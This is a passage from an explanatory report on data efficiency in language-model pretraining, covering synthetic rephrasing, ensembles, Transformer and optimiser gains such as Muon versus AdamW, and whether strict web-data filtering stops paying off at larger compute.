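Another way to learn more from a small collection of text is to have a language model rewrite it. In their 2026 paper on synthetic documents, Kim and colleagues got their gain of 1.48 with 32 rephrasings of each web page. More rephrasings seemed unlikely to help, so they looked for better ways to use the same number of generations.

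They found that one long document worked better than many short ones. Joining all the rephrasings of a page end to end, with the original last, raised the gain to 1.64. In a second method, they cut each page into pieces and inserted machine-written reasoning that connects the preceding text to what follows. This raised the gain to 1.80. As the number of generations per page rose from 4 to 32, the advantage of long documents over separate rephrasings grew from 0.02 to 0.07 in loss. Long documents also helped on long scientific papers, and their benefit added to that of ensembling.

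Unlike the earlier gains, these may come partly from knowledge in text beyond the 200 million tokens. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was far more capable than the 300-million-parameter network in training and had learned from far more text. Kim and colleagues argue that this outside knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, partly because more capable students benefited more from the synthetic text. They have not tested a generator trained on the same 200 million tokens, which would be too weak to follow instructions. That test matters for whether the gain would last, because a developer at the frontier would have no stronger model to generate the text.

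### A tenfold gain at 100 million tokens

The highest reported gains for training from scratch come from the Slowrun, an open challenge run by the research company Q Labs to reach the lowest loss on 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency from an ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total. The networks also ran some of their middle layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters.

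Mandal and colleagues, most of them at Q Labs, then found a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They trained only two networks, for 128 passes each. The learning rate rose and fell every two passes, and they saved a copy of each network at the end of every cycle, for 128 copies in all. After the first few cycles, each copy also learned to match the predictions of the copy before it. They chose how much weight to give each copy by testing combinations on a small set of held-out text. The method raised the gain to about 12, and a larger version with 960 passes in total reached 12.9.

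Much of Q Labs' gain comes from the choice of baseline, a set of reference losses from a small open-source project called nanochat. The baseline loss is 4.73 at 100 million tokens and 3.37 at 400 million. A single Q Labs network trained on 100 million tokens had a loss of 3.80 after one pass of normal training, already a 2.3-fold gain in data efficiency, and 3.365 after four passes, a 4.0-fold gain. A better network and a few repetitions therefore account for the first factor of 4, and the ensemble and its many extra passes account for roughly another 2.5. Kim and colleagues' figure of 3.75 is smaller partly because their baseline already included repetition.

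Each result comes from a single run, although repeat runs during development differed by only about 0.001 in loss. The more serious limit is that the challenge fixes the amount of text, so the results don't show whether the gain grows or shrinks with more text.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

The main objection to all this work is that the experiments are much smaller than commercial training runs. Kim and colleagues forecast a lasting gain from training sets whose sizes span a factor of eight. Reaching 10 trillion tokens means extending their curves to about 6,000 times the size of their largest set. The curves fit the data almost exactly, but this is weak evidence because each has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only four points.

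They recognised this and tried a harder test. The curve for regularised networks, fitted on sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters, predicted the losses at 1.5 and 3.2 billion to within 0.005 and 0.008. That is encouraging, but the curve is nearly flat there, falling by only about 0.02 between the two sizes. The test also stayed at 200 million tokens, so it checked extrapolation to larger networks but not to more text.

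The points for the larger training sets are probably the least reliable. Kim and colleagues used the same four network sizes for every training set, so their largest network had seven parameters per token at 200 million tokens but fewer than one at 1.6 billion. They therefore had to extrapolate further at 1.6 billion tokens to estimate the loss of an infinitely large network. Their checks with different random seeds did not cover these longer extrapolations.

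There is also a reason to expect smaller gains in ordinary commercial training. Strong weight decay and masking both prevent a network from memorising its training text, and both matter most when the network is large relative to the amount of text. A model trained for one pass at 20 tokens per parameter has much less chance to memorise. The gains could still grow again as compute outgrows the supply of text, because developers would then train larger networks on the same text for more passes.

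Copying the small experiments exactly, at seven parameters per token, would require a network of 70 trillion parameters for a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Eight passes over the data would take about 3 × 10^28 operations, nearly 70 times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4, and an ensemble would multiply that by its number of members. A smaller network might keep much of the gain, but that depends on how the gain changes with the ratio of parameters to tokens, which none of these groups has measured beyond 1.6 billion tokens.

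## New architectures and optimisers

Weight decay, masking and ensembles help most when text is scarce. Developers also look for better architectures and optimisers, which would help with any amount of text. Some studies measure how many tokens a network needs to reach a given loss, and others measure how much compute it needs. The savings in tokens and compute can differ when the new method uses more compute per token, or when the size of the network changes with the budget.

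### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

In 2024, Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that training had become about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain with controlled experiments, all measured in compute. They ran ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. In each ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

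The largest gain, 1.87, came from normalising before each block of the network instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. Replacing SGD, a simpler optimiser, with the now standard AdamW gave a gain of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding the order of the tokens gave 1.44. A newer activation function (the curve applied to each number between layers) gave 1.17, and the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent.

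Together, all the tested changes improved on an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the Transformer, by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisers raises the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Transformers against LSTMs

These experiments used very little compute, so they would miss any gain that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and fitted a curve to each architecture's results. An LSTM processes one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can directly access every earlier token.

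On the fitted curves, the Transformer's gain rises from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77. The gain grows because the Transformer's exponent, given earlier as 0.093, is larger than the LSTM's, 0.067.

By contrast, the gain from changes made to the Transformer since 2017 appears to depend little on scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, close enough to the modern Transformer's 0.093 that they treat the improvements as independent of scale. If the difference is real, the gain would grow by a factor of 1.8 over a millionfold increase in compute, compared with almost 50 for the switch from LSTMs. SGD and AdamW also had similar exponents,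 although the SGD runs were less stable.

### Gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues found that combining changes improved training efficiency by much less than the product of their individual gains. The individual gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7, but the combined changes made training only 7.9 times as efficient. For the four post-2017 changes alone, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33.

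They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts were not designed for that engine. Similarly, removing one component from a modern network may lower its performance by more than the component actually contributed to progress.

The size of the shortfall depends on the measurement method. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a combined gain of 2.7 times for the post-2017 changes and 5.9 times for all the changes. Both are still below the products of the individual gains, so multiplying gains from separate papers would probably overstate the total.

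### From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's

Gains can also grow with scale without any change to the network. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much less compute is needed after switching from Kaplan's split of compute, which increases parameters faster than tokens, to Chinchilla's, which increases both equally. They assumed that Hoffmann's scaling law was true, worked out the loss that Kaplan's split would give at each compute budget, and then calculated how much compute Chinchilla's split would need to reach the same loss.

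The table below applies their formulas at five budgets. They used Hoffmann's published constants, so the last column repeats the calculation with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants.

| Compute (operations) | Parameters under Kaplan's split | Tokens under Kaplan's split | Gain from switching, published constants | Gain from switching, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 9 million | 1.8 billion | 1.5 | 1.5 |
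| 10^19 | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 18 | 7 |

At 10^19 operations, Kaplan's split gives about 23 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20, so the two recipes perform equally well and an experiment at that budget would not have revealed a problem with Kaplan's advice. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, Kaplan's split gives less than one token per parameter. According to later work that they cite, Kaplan's error came from using small models, leaving out the parameters that represent individual tokens, and using a fixed warm-up period for the learning rate.

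The table shows how much a developer who followed Kaplan's advice exactly would have gained from the correction. For many past models, nobody outside the company knows which split it used.

### How far the extrapolation goes

At the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's split, 3.7 to Chinchilla's split, and 2.6 to improvements that do not depend on scale. Together, these factors make up the total of 3,360 mentioned earlier, which is about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

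The factor of 352 is the weakest part of the estimate. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and used about 2 × 10^17 operations by the 6 × N × D rule, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, but about 19 million were in the table that represents individual tokens. Only about 1.2 million processed the sequence, which is a weak basis for predicting how a large LSTM would behave.

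The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate and found that one layer worked better than two, but they acknowledge that a wider search might have narrowed the gap.

Even if the estimate is right, current methods may not be improving quickly. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, and assume that the mixture gives a constant twofold gain in efficiency. The series appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no growth in efficiency when compared with ordinary Transformers.

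### What Muon does differently

Gundlach and colleagues did not test Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024 whose gain over AdamW is disputed. AdamW adjusts each parameter independently. It keeps two running averages for each one, the first of its gradient (the direction and steepness of the change in loss) and the second of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

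Muon adjusts whole matrices. Most of a Transformer's parameters form matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient for each matrix, M, which one can write as

M = UΣV^T

U and V describe a set of directions, and Σ holds the strength of M in each direction. Muon sets every strength to about 1 and updates the weight matrix with UV^T. It approximates UV^T with five rounds of matrix multiplication because computing it exactly would be slow.

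Suppose M is a two-by-two matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). Its strength is 10 in the direction where the two inputs rise together, and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. On its first step, AdamW would turn all four entries into 1, which eliminates the weaker direction. Muon would produce the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a strength of 1 in both directions, so the network can learn from weak patterns as well as dominant ones. Developers normally use AdamW for the parameters that Muon doesn't update, including those that represent tokens.

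### Twofold or 10 percent?

The best-known report of a twofold saving is about compute. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared Muon with AdamW at five model sizes from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon matched AdamW with about 52 percent of the compute. The fitted exponents relating loss to compute are 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW, so the gain should shrink by about 8 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, though this figure is very rough because the exponents are rounded.

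In *Muon*, Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) report a similar saving in compute for models of 17 million to 203 million parameters, and say it grows slightly with model size. However, they also report a saving of only 10 to 15 percent in tokens, which is hard to reconcile with halving the compute.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured the gain in tokens and found it much smaller. They tuned each optimiser separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. Tuning only AdamW's learning rate in a widely used recipe made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. A new optimiser could therefore appear to double training speed only because the baseline's learning rate was poorly tuned.

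The best optimisers had a gain of about 1.4 over tuned AdamW at 130 million parameters, but Muon's gain fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion training tokens, Muon averaged 67.0 percent on benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.2 percent. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. However, at a fixed model size, the gain of Muon and similar optimisers grew with the amount of training text.

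Tuning probably explains part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues searched for good AdamW settings, but their learning rates were all below 0.001. Wen and colleagues generally found that the best learning rates at 520 million parameters were between 0.004 and 0.008. The two groups used different networks and batch sizes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

It is hard to judge from losses alone whether Muon's efficiency gain over AdamW declines with model size. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), Muon's loss was lower than AdamW's by 0.057 at 124 million parameters, 0.042 at 350 million and 0.041 at 760 million. The difference in loss would shrink even if the efficiency gain were constant.

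### Hyperball and the size of the weights

A modification of Muon may recover some of the lost gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that many networks normalise their internal numbers. In these networks, doubling every entry of a weight matrix hardly changes the output, which depends mainly on the matrix's direction, meaning the relative sizes of its entries. An update of a given size changes the direction of a small matrix more than that of a large one. Weight decay indirectly increases this change by keeping matrices small.

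The Hyperball method controls the turning directly. It scales each update to a chosen fraction of the weight matrix's size, applies it, and then rescales the matrix to its initial size. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon needed about 10 percent fewer tokens than AdamW by the paper's measure of speedup, while Muon with Hyperball needed 20 to 30 percent fewer. This saving grew as training lengthened from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter.

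A separate test at 130 million parameters gives some reason to expect the gain to last. The loss floor fitted over 1 billion to 128 billion training tokens was 3.065 with Hyperball and 3.079 with ordinary Muon. If that small difference is real, Hyperball's gain would keep growing with more text.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. When researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball reached a final loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. By the corrected scaling law, which was fitted to different text, that would be equivalent to training on more than twice as many tokens. Since the researchers chose both optimisers' hyperparameters by hand, a poorly tuned AdamW baseline could account for some of this unusually large gain.

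### A gain overstated tenfold

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, November 2026) showed how much tuning can matter even when comparing two versions of Muon. One version uses constant weight decay, and the other weakens it as the learning rate falls. With the same settings, the second version's loss was 0.035 bits per byte lower, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52. When Xin tuned each version separately, the difference fell to 0.0026 bits per byte and the gain to 1.03. The shared weight decay was too strong for both versions, but it hurt the constant version more.

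At the smallest size, the remaining advantage appeared in all four pairs of runs. With a simpler tuning search that Xin could repeat at every size, the advantage grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte as the active parameters (those used for each token) increased from 1.9 million to 15 million. Without tuning, the difference fell from 0.035 to 0.024 over the same range, which would have wrongly suggested a large gain that shrinks with scale.

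The trend is based on three sizes, with only one run per setting at the two larger ones. Some of the best settings also seemed to be just outside the range Xin tested, so finer tuning could change the result.

### Larger models and larger batches

Results from much larger models contradict the prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a report from NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter network and mixtures of experts with up to 72 billion parameters on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP, another optimiser that works on whole matrices, consistently beat AdamW with the same number of training tokens. The researchers transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching the average size of their updates, which is less thorough than tuning each optimiser separately.

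Batch size may account for some of this advantage. A batch is the text that a network processes before each update, and larger batches let developers spread the work over more chips. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW got worse with very large batches, while Muon and SOAP still worked well with up to 100 million tokens per batch. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also finds that Muon retains its data efficiency better than AdamW as batches grow. Semenov and colleagues ranked other optimisers above Muon in a benchmark, but Wen and colleagues (2025) attribute that result largely to the use of small batches, of 100,000 tokens or fewer.

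Muon's gain therefore seems to shrink as the network gets larger but grow with longer training and larger batches. Commercial runs are larger in all three respects, so a trend measured along only one of them is a poor guide to the gain in such runs. Developers have nonetheless adopted Muon for very large models. The PyTorch deep-learning library project lists GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI, among them, which shows that Muon works at that scale but not how much it saves.

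### When fewer tokens take longer

An optimiser that needs fewer tokens does not always need less training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained two language models of 18 million and 34 million parameters on a single chip. Muon had the lower loss in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on both language models when training time was equal. Updating the parameters took more than half of Muon's training time and about 9 percent of AdamW's.

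That overhead should matter less in larger runs, because they do much more computation before each update. According to Liu and colleagues, the optimiser usually takes 1 to 3 percent as long as the forward and backward passes. The overhead can still be substantial when a developer splits each matrix across many chips, since Muon must gather the pieces before updating the matrix.

In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on image generators of 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. After the same number of training examples, images from the models trained with Muon scored 12.9 to 19.1 percent better on a standard measure of quality, and the gain showed no sign of disappearing at larger sizes. However, each Muon update took longer. Performing the full Muon calculation on only one step in three, and using an update that needed less computation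 on the other two, cut the time per step by 16 to 24 percent and kept image quality about the same or better.

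## Selecting better data: a gain that can reverse

Besides changing the architecture or optimiser, developers can change the training data, mainly by choosing which web pages to keep. In published experiments, selecting text well has saved more compute than any optimiser in the previous section. But filters work by discarding text, and a large enough network can learn from the discarded text, so the gain can shrink with scale and eventually reverse.

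### How developers filter the web

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One widely used copy, DCLM-Pool, holds 240 trillion tokens from before 2023. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five common filters to a random sample of this pool and measured how much text each kept.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens kept (percent) |
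|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a small classifier scores as English | 28.2 |
| Repetition | Pages with few duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3 |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4 |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three of these rules and several similar ones | 13 |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages, minus duplicates, that a quality classifier scores highly | 2.1 |

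The quality classifier is a fast, simple program that judges a page by its words and short phrases. Its developers trained it to tell ordinary web pages from examples of good text, which were answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and a collection of instructions with responses. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), this classifier beat more elaborate methods, including asking a language model to grade each page. The developers had found the good examples by trial and error, testing candidates against benchmarks.

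In practice, "quality" means resemblance to text that raises benchmark scores. The 2025 paper makes this explicit with benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. The method ranks a sample of 10 million pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks, trains a classifier to recognise the top tenth, and applies it to the whole pool. The researchers trained over 500 models to measure the effect. On text that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules, BETR had a compute-equivalent gain of 4.7 over no further selection and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline.

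The gains behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On a second pool, Nemotron-CC, BETR's gain over no selection was 10.4 points on easy school science questions but only 1.8 on Winogrande. The gain also depended on choosing the right benchmarks in advance. The researchers trained networks of 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of RefinedWeb text, then tested them on 39 other benchmarks. BETR's selection averaged 44.2 percent, the same as no selection, while DCLM-Baseline averaged 46.3 percent. On Nemotron-CC, BETR beat no selection on these benchmarks but still trailed DCLM-Baseline.

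On some tests, filtering the training data can raise a model's score from near chance to well above it. A 7-billion-parameter network trained on 140 billion tokens of RefinedWeb text scored 27.4 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, where guessing would score about 25 percent. The same network scored 52.8 percent when trained on text selected by the DCLM-Baseline filter. Without that filter, the network needed ten times as much text to reach 54.6 percent, so the filter improved data efficiency on this test by a factor of a little under ten.

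### Quality against quantity

Filtering has little downside as long as the developer has more text than the training run can use. DCLM-Baseline leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, enough for a run of 1 trillion tokens without repetition. But at 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes over the filtered text. By the rule of thumb given earlier, repeated text begins to lose value after about four passes.

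Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add quality to the usual scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^g)

Q measures the quality of the text and is 1 for clean text and closer to 0 for corrupted text. The exponent g sets how much quality matters. If a developer uses every available token once, then with Besiroglu and colleagues' value of 0.37 for b, keeping only 13 percent of the tokens multiplies the data penalty by 2.1. The filter therefore helps only if it raises Q^g by more than that factor.

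Subramanyam and colleagues tested their law by adding known amounts of noise to translations and web text, which let them set Q, but nobody knows the value of Q for Common Crawl. Like the usual law, theirs has separate terms for network size and text, so it can't describe a filter that helps a small network and harms a large one.

### Twelvefold from data, under fourfold from models

At small scale, better data has contributed more than better models. In a September 2026 experiment, researchers took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained networks using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 operations each. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was far larger and had much more sophisticated filtering.

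The researchers compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable when the training text changes. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from six years of better model recipes.

They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But the gains in compute do not multiply. The combined improvement of 1.57 times a year comes to about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44. Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains from architectural changes do not multiply.

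The relative gains from better data and better models may be quite different in a commercial run. The experiment's budget of 10^19 operations is a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that such a run might use, and many changes to model recipes are meant to keep very large runs stable or to handle long passages. The researchers think model research contributed mainly by making more compute usable, which their experiment could not measure. They also expect better data to matter less for large networks, which have capacity to spare.

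The choice of benchmarks matters too. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because multiple-choice questions in everyday English do not test knowledge of patents or code. A coding benchmark could have reversed the order. The researchers also tuned little besides the learning rate, and they ran each combination of recipe and collection in the full grid only once.

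### Filtering less as compute grows

Goyal, Maini and colleagues argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that looser filters are better when compute is plentiful. They studied models that learn to match images with captions. A strict filter leaves few examples, so a developer with a large compute budget has to repeat them many times, and the model learns less from each repetition.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports the same trend in language models that saw each text only once, so repetition cannot fully explain it. The researchers kept the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent of the text as ranked by BETR, and fitted a formula for the best percentage to keep at each compute budget C. The formula was 0.00004 × C^0.25 for Nemotron-CC and 0.006 × C^0.14 for RefinedWeb. The table applies both formulas.

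| Compute (operations) | Best share of Nemotron-CC (percent) | Best share of RefinedWeb (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4 | 4 |
| 10^22 | 13 | 7 |
| 10^24 | 40 | 14 |
| 10^26 | 100 | 26 |

The scaling runs used at most 6 × 10^21 operations, so only the first row lies within their range. The formulas for the two pools agree there, but at 10^26 operations, keeping everything is best under one formula and discarding about three-quarters is best under the other. According to the paper, a power law may also not hold as the share kept approaches 100 percent. Looser filtering may work for Nemotron-CC because its makers had already removed near-duplicates and used a language model to rephrase many of the pages.

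Most of this loosening seems to come from larger networks rather than longer training. When the researchers fixed the network at 6.6 billion parameters and only added text, the exponent on Nemotron-CC fell from 0.25 to 0.13. Developers often train a fairly small network for a long time so that it is cheaper to run, and in that case they should probably filter more strictly than the table indicates.

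### Removing the filter altogether

Mohri and colleagues took this trend to its limit by testing whether, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. They drew about 670 million tokens at random from DCLM-Pool and made five filtered versions of the sample. They trained networks of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version and on the raw sample, tuning the weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

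They measured loss on three other collections: cleaned web pages, educational pages and machine-written text. These collections look more like filtered text than like the raw web, so if anything, this test should favour the filters.

As the compute budget rose, the raw sample went from the worst of the six training sets to the best. At 15 million parameters, the network trained on it did worse than those trained on the first four filtered versions in the table above, and showed no sign of catching up even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. At 330 million parameters and above, the raw sample beat all five filtered versions after enough passes, and larger networks reached that point sooner. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from the 1-billion-parameter network trained on the raw sample.

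The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, far too few for a large network, which may have made the comparison unfair. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, slightly more than RefinedWeb had left. The raw sample still gave better results with a large enough network and enough training. Results on three easy benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

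The English filter removed 72 percent of the tokens, so much of the raw sample is probably sensible text in other languages. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit to large networks came from that text and how much from low-quality English.

### Shuffled words and random letters

Mohri and colleagues tested how much junk text a network can tolerate by adding two artificial kinds to the raw sample. For one kind, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random, so the text contained nothing worth learning. Adding it raised the loss of small networks, but the harm shrank as the networks grew. An amount equal to 20 percent of the sample even helped slightly, perhaps by acting as regularisation.

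The other kind of junk was additional web pages with the words shuffled within each page. These pages also harmed the smallest network. But at 330 million parameters, most of the mixtures with shuffled pages beat the raw sample alone after about 11 billion tokens of training. The exception had eight times as much shuffled text as real text, and its loss was still falling when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

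Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words occur together. If a page contains "The capital of France is Paris", then "France" and "Paris" are still on the same page after shuffling, so a network can learn that they are connected.

The network trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a document. Before any words have appeared, nothing indicates whether the page is normal or shuffled, so the network's prediction has to allow for both. Mohri and colleagues do not expect larger networks to overcome this, but it affects only a few tokens per document.

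### Why a large network can ignore bad text

Mohri and colleagues offer two simple mathematical models of these results. In one, the training text contains several tasks, and the network is a single matrix of rank r, so it can represent only r independent patterns. Each task has a strength, which rises with how often the task occurs. The best possible network learns the r strongest patterns, and its error is the sum of the squared strengths of the rest, plus noise that no network can remove.

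Suppose advertising has a strength of 3 and encyclopaedia articles have a strength of 2. A network of rank 1 learns only the advertising, so its avoidable error is 2² = 4, all on the encyclopaedia articles. Removing the advertising would help this network a great deal. A network of rank 2 learns both patterns and has no avoidable error, so the advertising does it no harm.

The result assumes unlimited data and inputs that identify the task, as random letters do but the first word of a shuffled page does not. The model therefore explains why bad text need not harm a large network, but not why such text would help.

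The second model deals with false statements. It treats a network's answer to a question as a vote among similar training documents. If a share p of these documents supports the right answer, the penalty is the negative logarithm of p. A filter reduces this penalty only if it removes a larger share of the wrong documents than of the right ones. A very strict filter can fail to do so by removing nearly all the relevant documents.

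To estimate p, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and had a language model judge them. On medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. If every document counted equally, p would be 0.92 and the penalty 0.08, which is the most that even a perfect filter could take off the loss on such a question. The other three subjects had an even smaller share of contradicting documents. But the check was brief and would have missed topics on which false claims outnumber true ones.

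The effect of removing all the text about a subject, by contrast, grows with scale, because extra capacity cannot replace missing information. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training text of networks with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and found that this slowed the learning of medicine more in larger networks. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered network had used 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered one would need to reach the same loss on medical text. Removing whole documents slowed learning by a factor of only about 30.

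### A reversal at 10^30 operations

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the whole pool, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison of raw text with RefinedWeb using samples of up to 10 billion tokens and networks of up to 7 billion parameters. At 1 billion parameters, networks trained on raw text overtook those trained on RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. With a sample 15 times as large, it therefore took about 150 times as much training for raw text to overtake RefinedWeb.

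A network that is too small for its sample may never reach the crossing point. A network with 80 million parameters did better with raw text on the smallest sample but not on the largest. Even with tuned weight decay, loss rose again after very many passes, so extra training cannot always make up for a lack of parameters.

Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to forecast how much compute it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens to beat training on RefinedWeb. One forecast assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio they took from the model DeepSeek V4, and the other assumed four passes over the pool. Both came to about 10^30 operations. By the 6 × N × D rule, the first forecast implies a network of about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes over the pool, and the second implies about 170 trillion parameters.

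The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on the same crossing points and extend them to a pool 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample. Some of those crossing points were extrapolated from runs that stopped too early. The full pool also has a larger fraction of duplicate pages than a small random sample, which could reduce its value, although Mohri and colleagues do not expect this to change their conclusion.

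Besides keeping or deleting a page, developers can give good pages more weight, save them for the end of training, or have a language model rewrite the bad ones. Mohri and colleagues tested none of these options. They suggest that adding synthetic text might only raise the amount of compute at which raw text becomes the better choice. But if raw text helps mainly as a regulariser, synthetic text might always be better.

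Even if the forecast is right, filters will remain useful for some years. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 2,000 times fewer than the crossing point requires. Kaplan gave 10^26 operations as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. According to backslashN, that figure includes the stages after pretraining, and it is 10,000 times too low to reach the crossing point. At Epoch AI's growth rate of five times a year, closing the 10,000-fold gap would take almost six years.

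The reversal could come much sooner for developers with a small pool of data. On the sample of 10 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter network reached the crossing point after about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. A developer with a specialist archive, or with text in a language that is rare on the web, may already have enough compute for a strict filter to do more harm than good. Mohri and colleagues sampled the general web and tested mostly on English, so that developer would need to repeat the comparison on their own text.

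## Do larger models need less data?

A developer who is short of text can also train a larger network on the text available. By the corrected scaling law, a network with twice the parameters of a compute-optimal one reaches the same loss on 1.7 times less text, using about 15 percent more compute. By this measure, larger models need less data. Researchers disagree about whether size alone could let models learn from as little data as people do, and the answer depends on which kind of learning is being compared.

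### Three kinds of data efficiency

Data efficiency can mean how much data a network needs to learn from scratch, how much additional data it needs to learn a new task after pretraining, or how many examples it needs in its prompt (the text it receives as input). Learning from the prompt is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the network's parameters.

A model that learns very inefficiently from scratch can still learn efficiently from its prompt. In the LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Knoche points out that a leading language model, pretrained on trillions of tokens, can use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. According to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), pretraining is many orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, while in-context learning is much closer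 to human efficiency but still well below it.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a model only on artificial sequences, then put Wikipedia text in its prompt, in six languages it had never seen. At first the model predicted the text no better than guessing, at 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes, or roughly 170,000 words of English, the figure was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. Some of that spread comes from the writing systems, because a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

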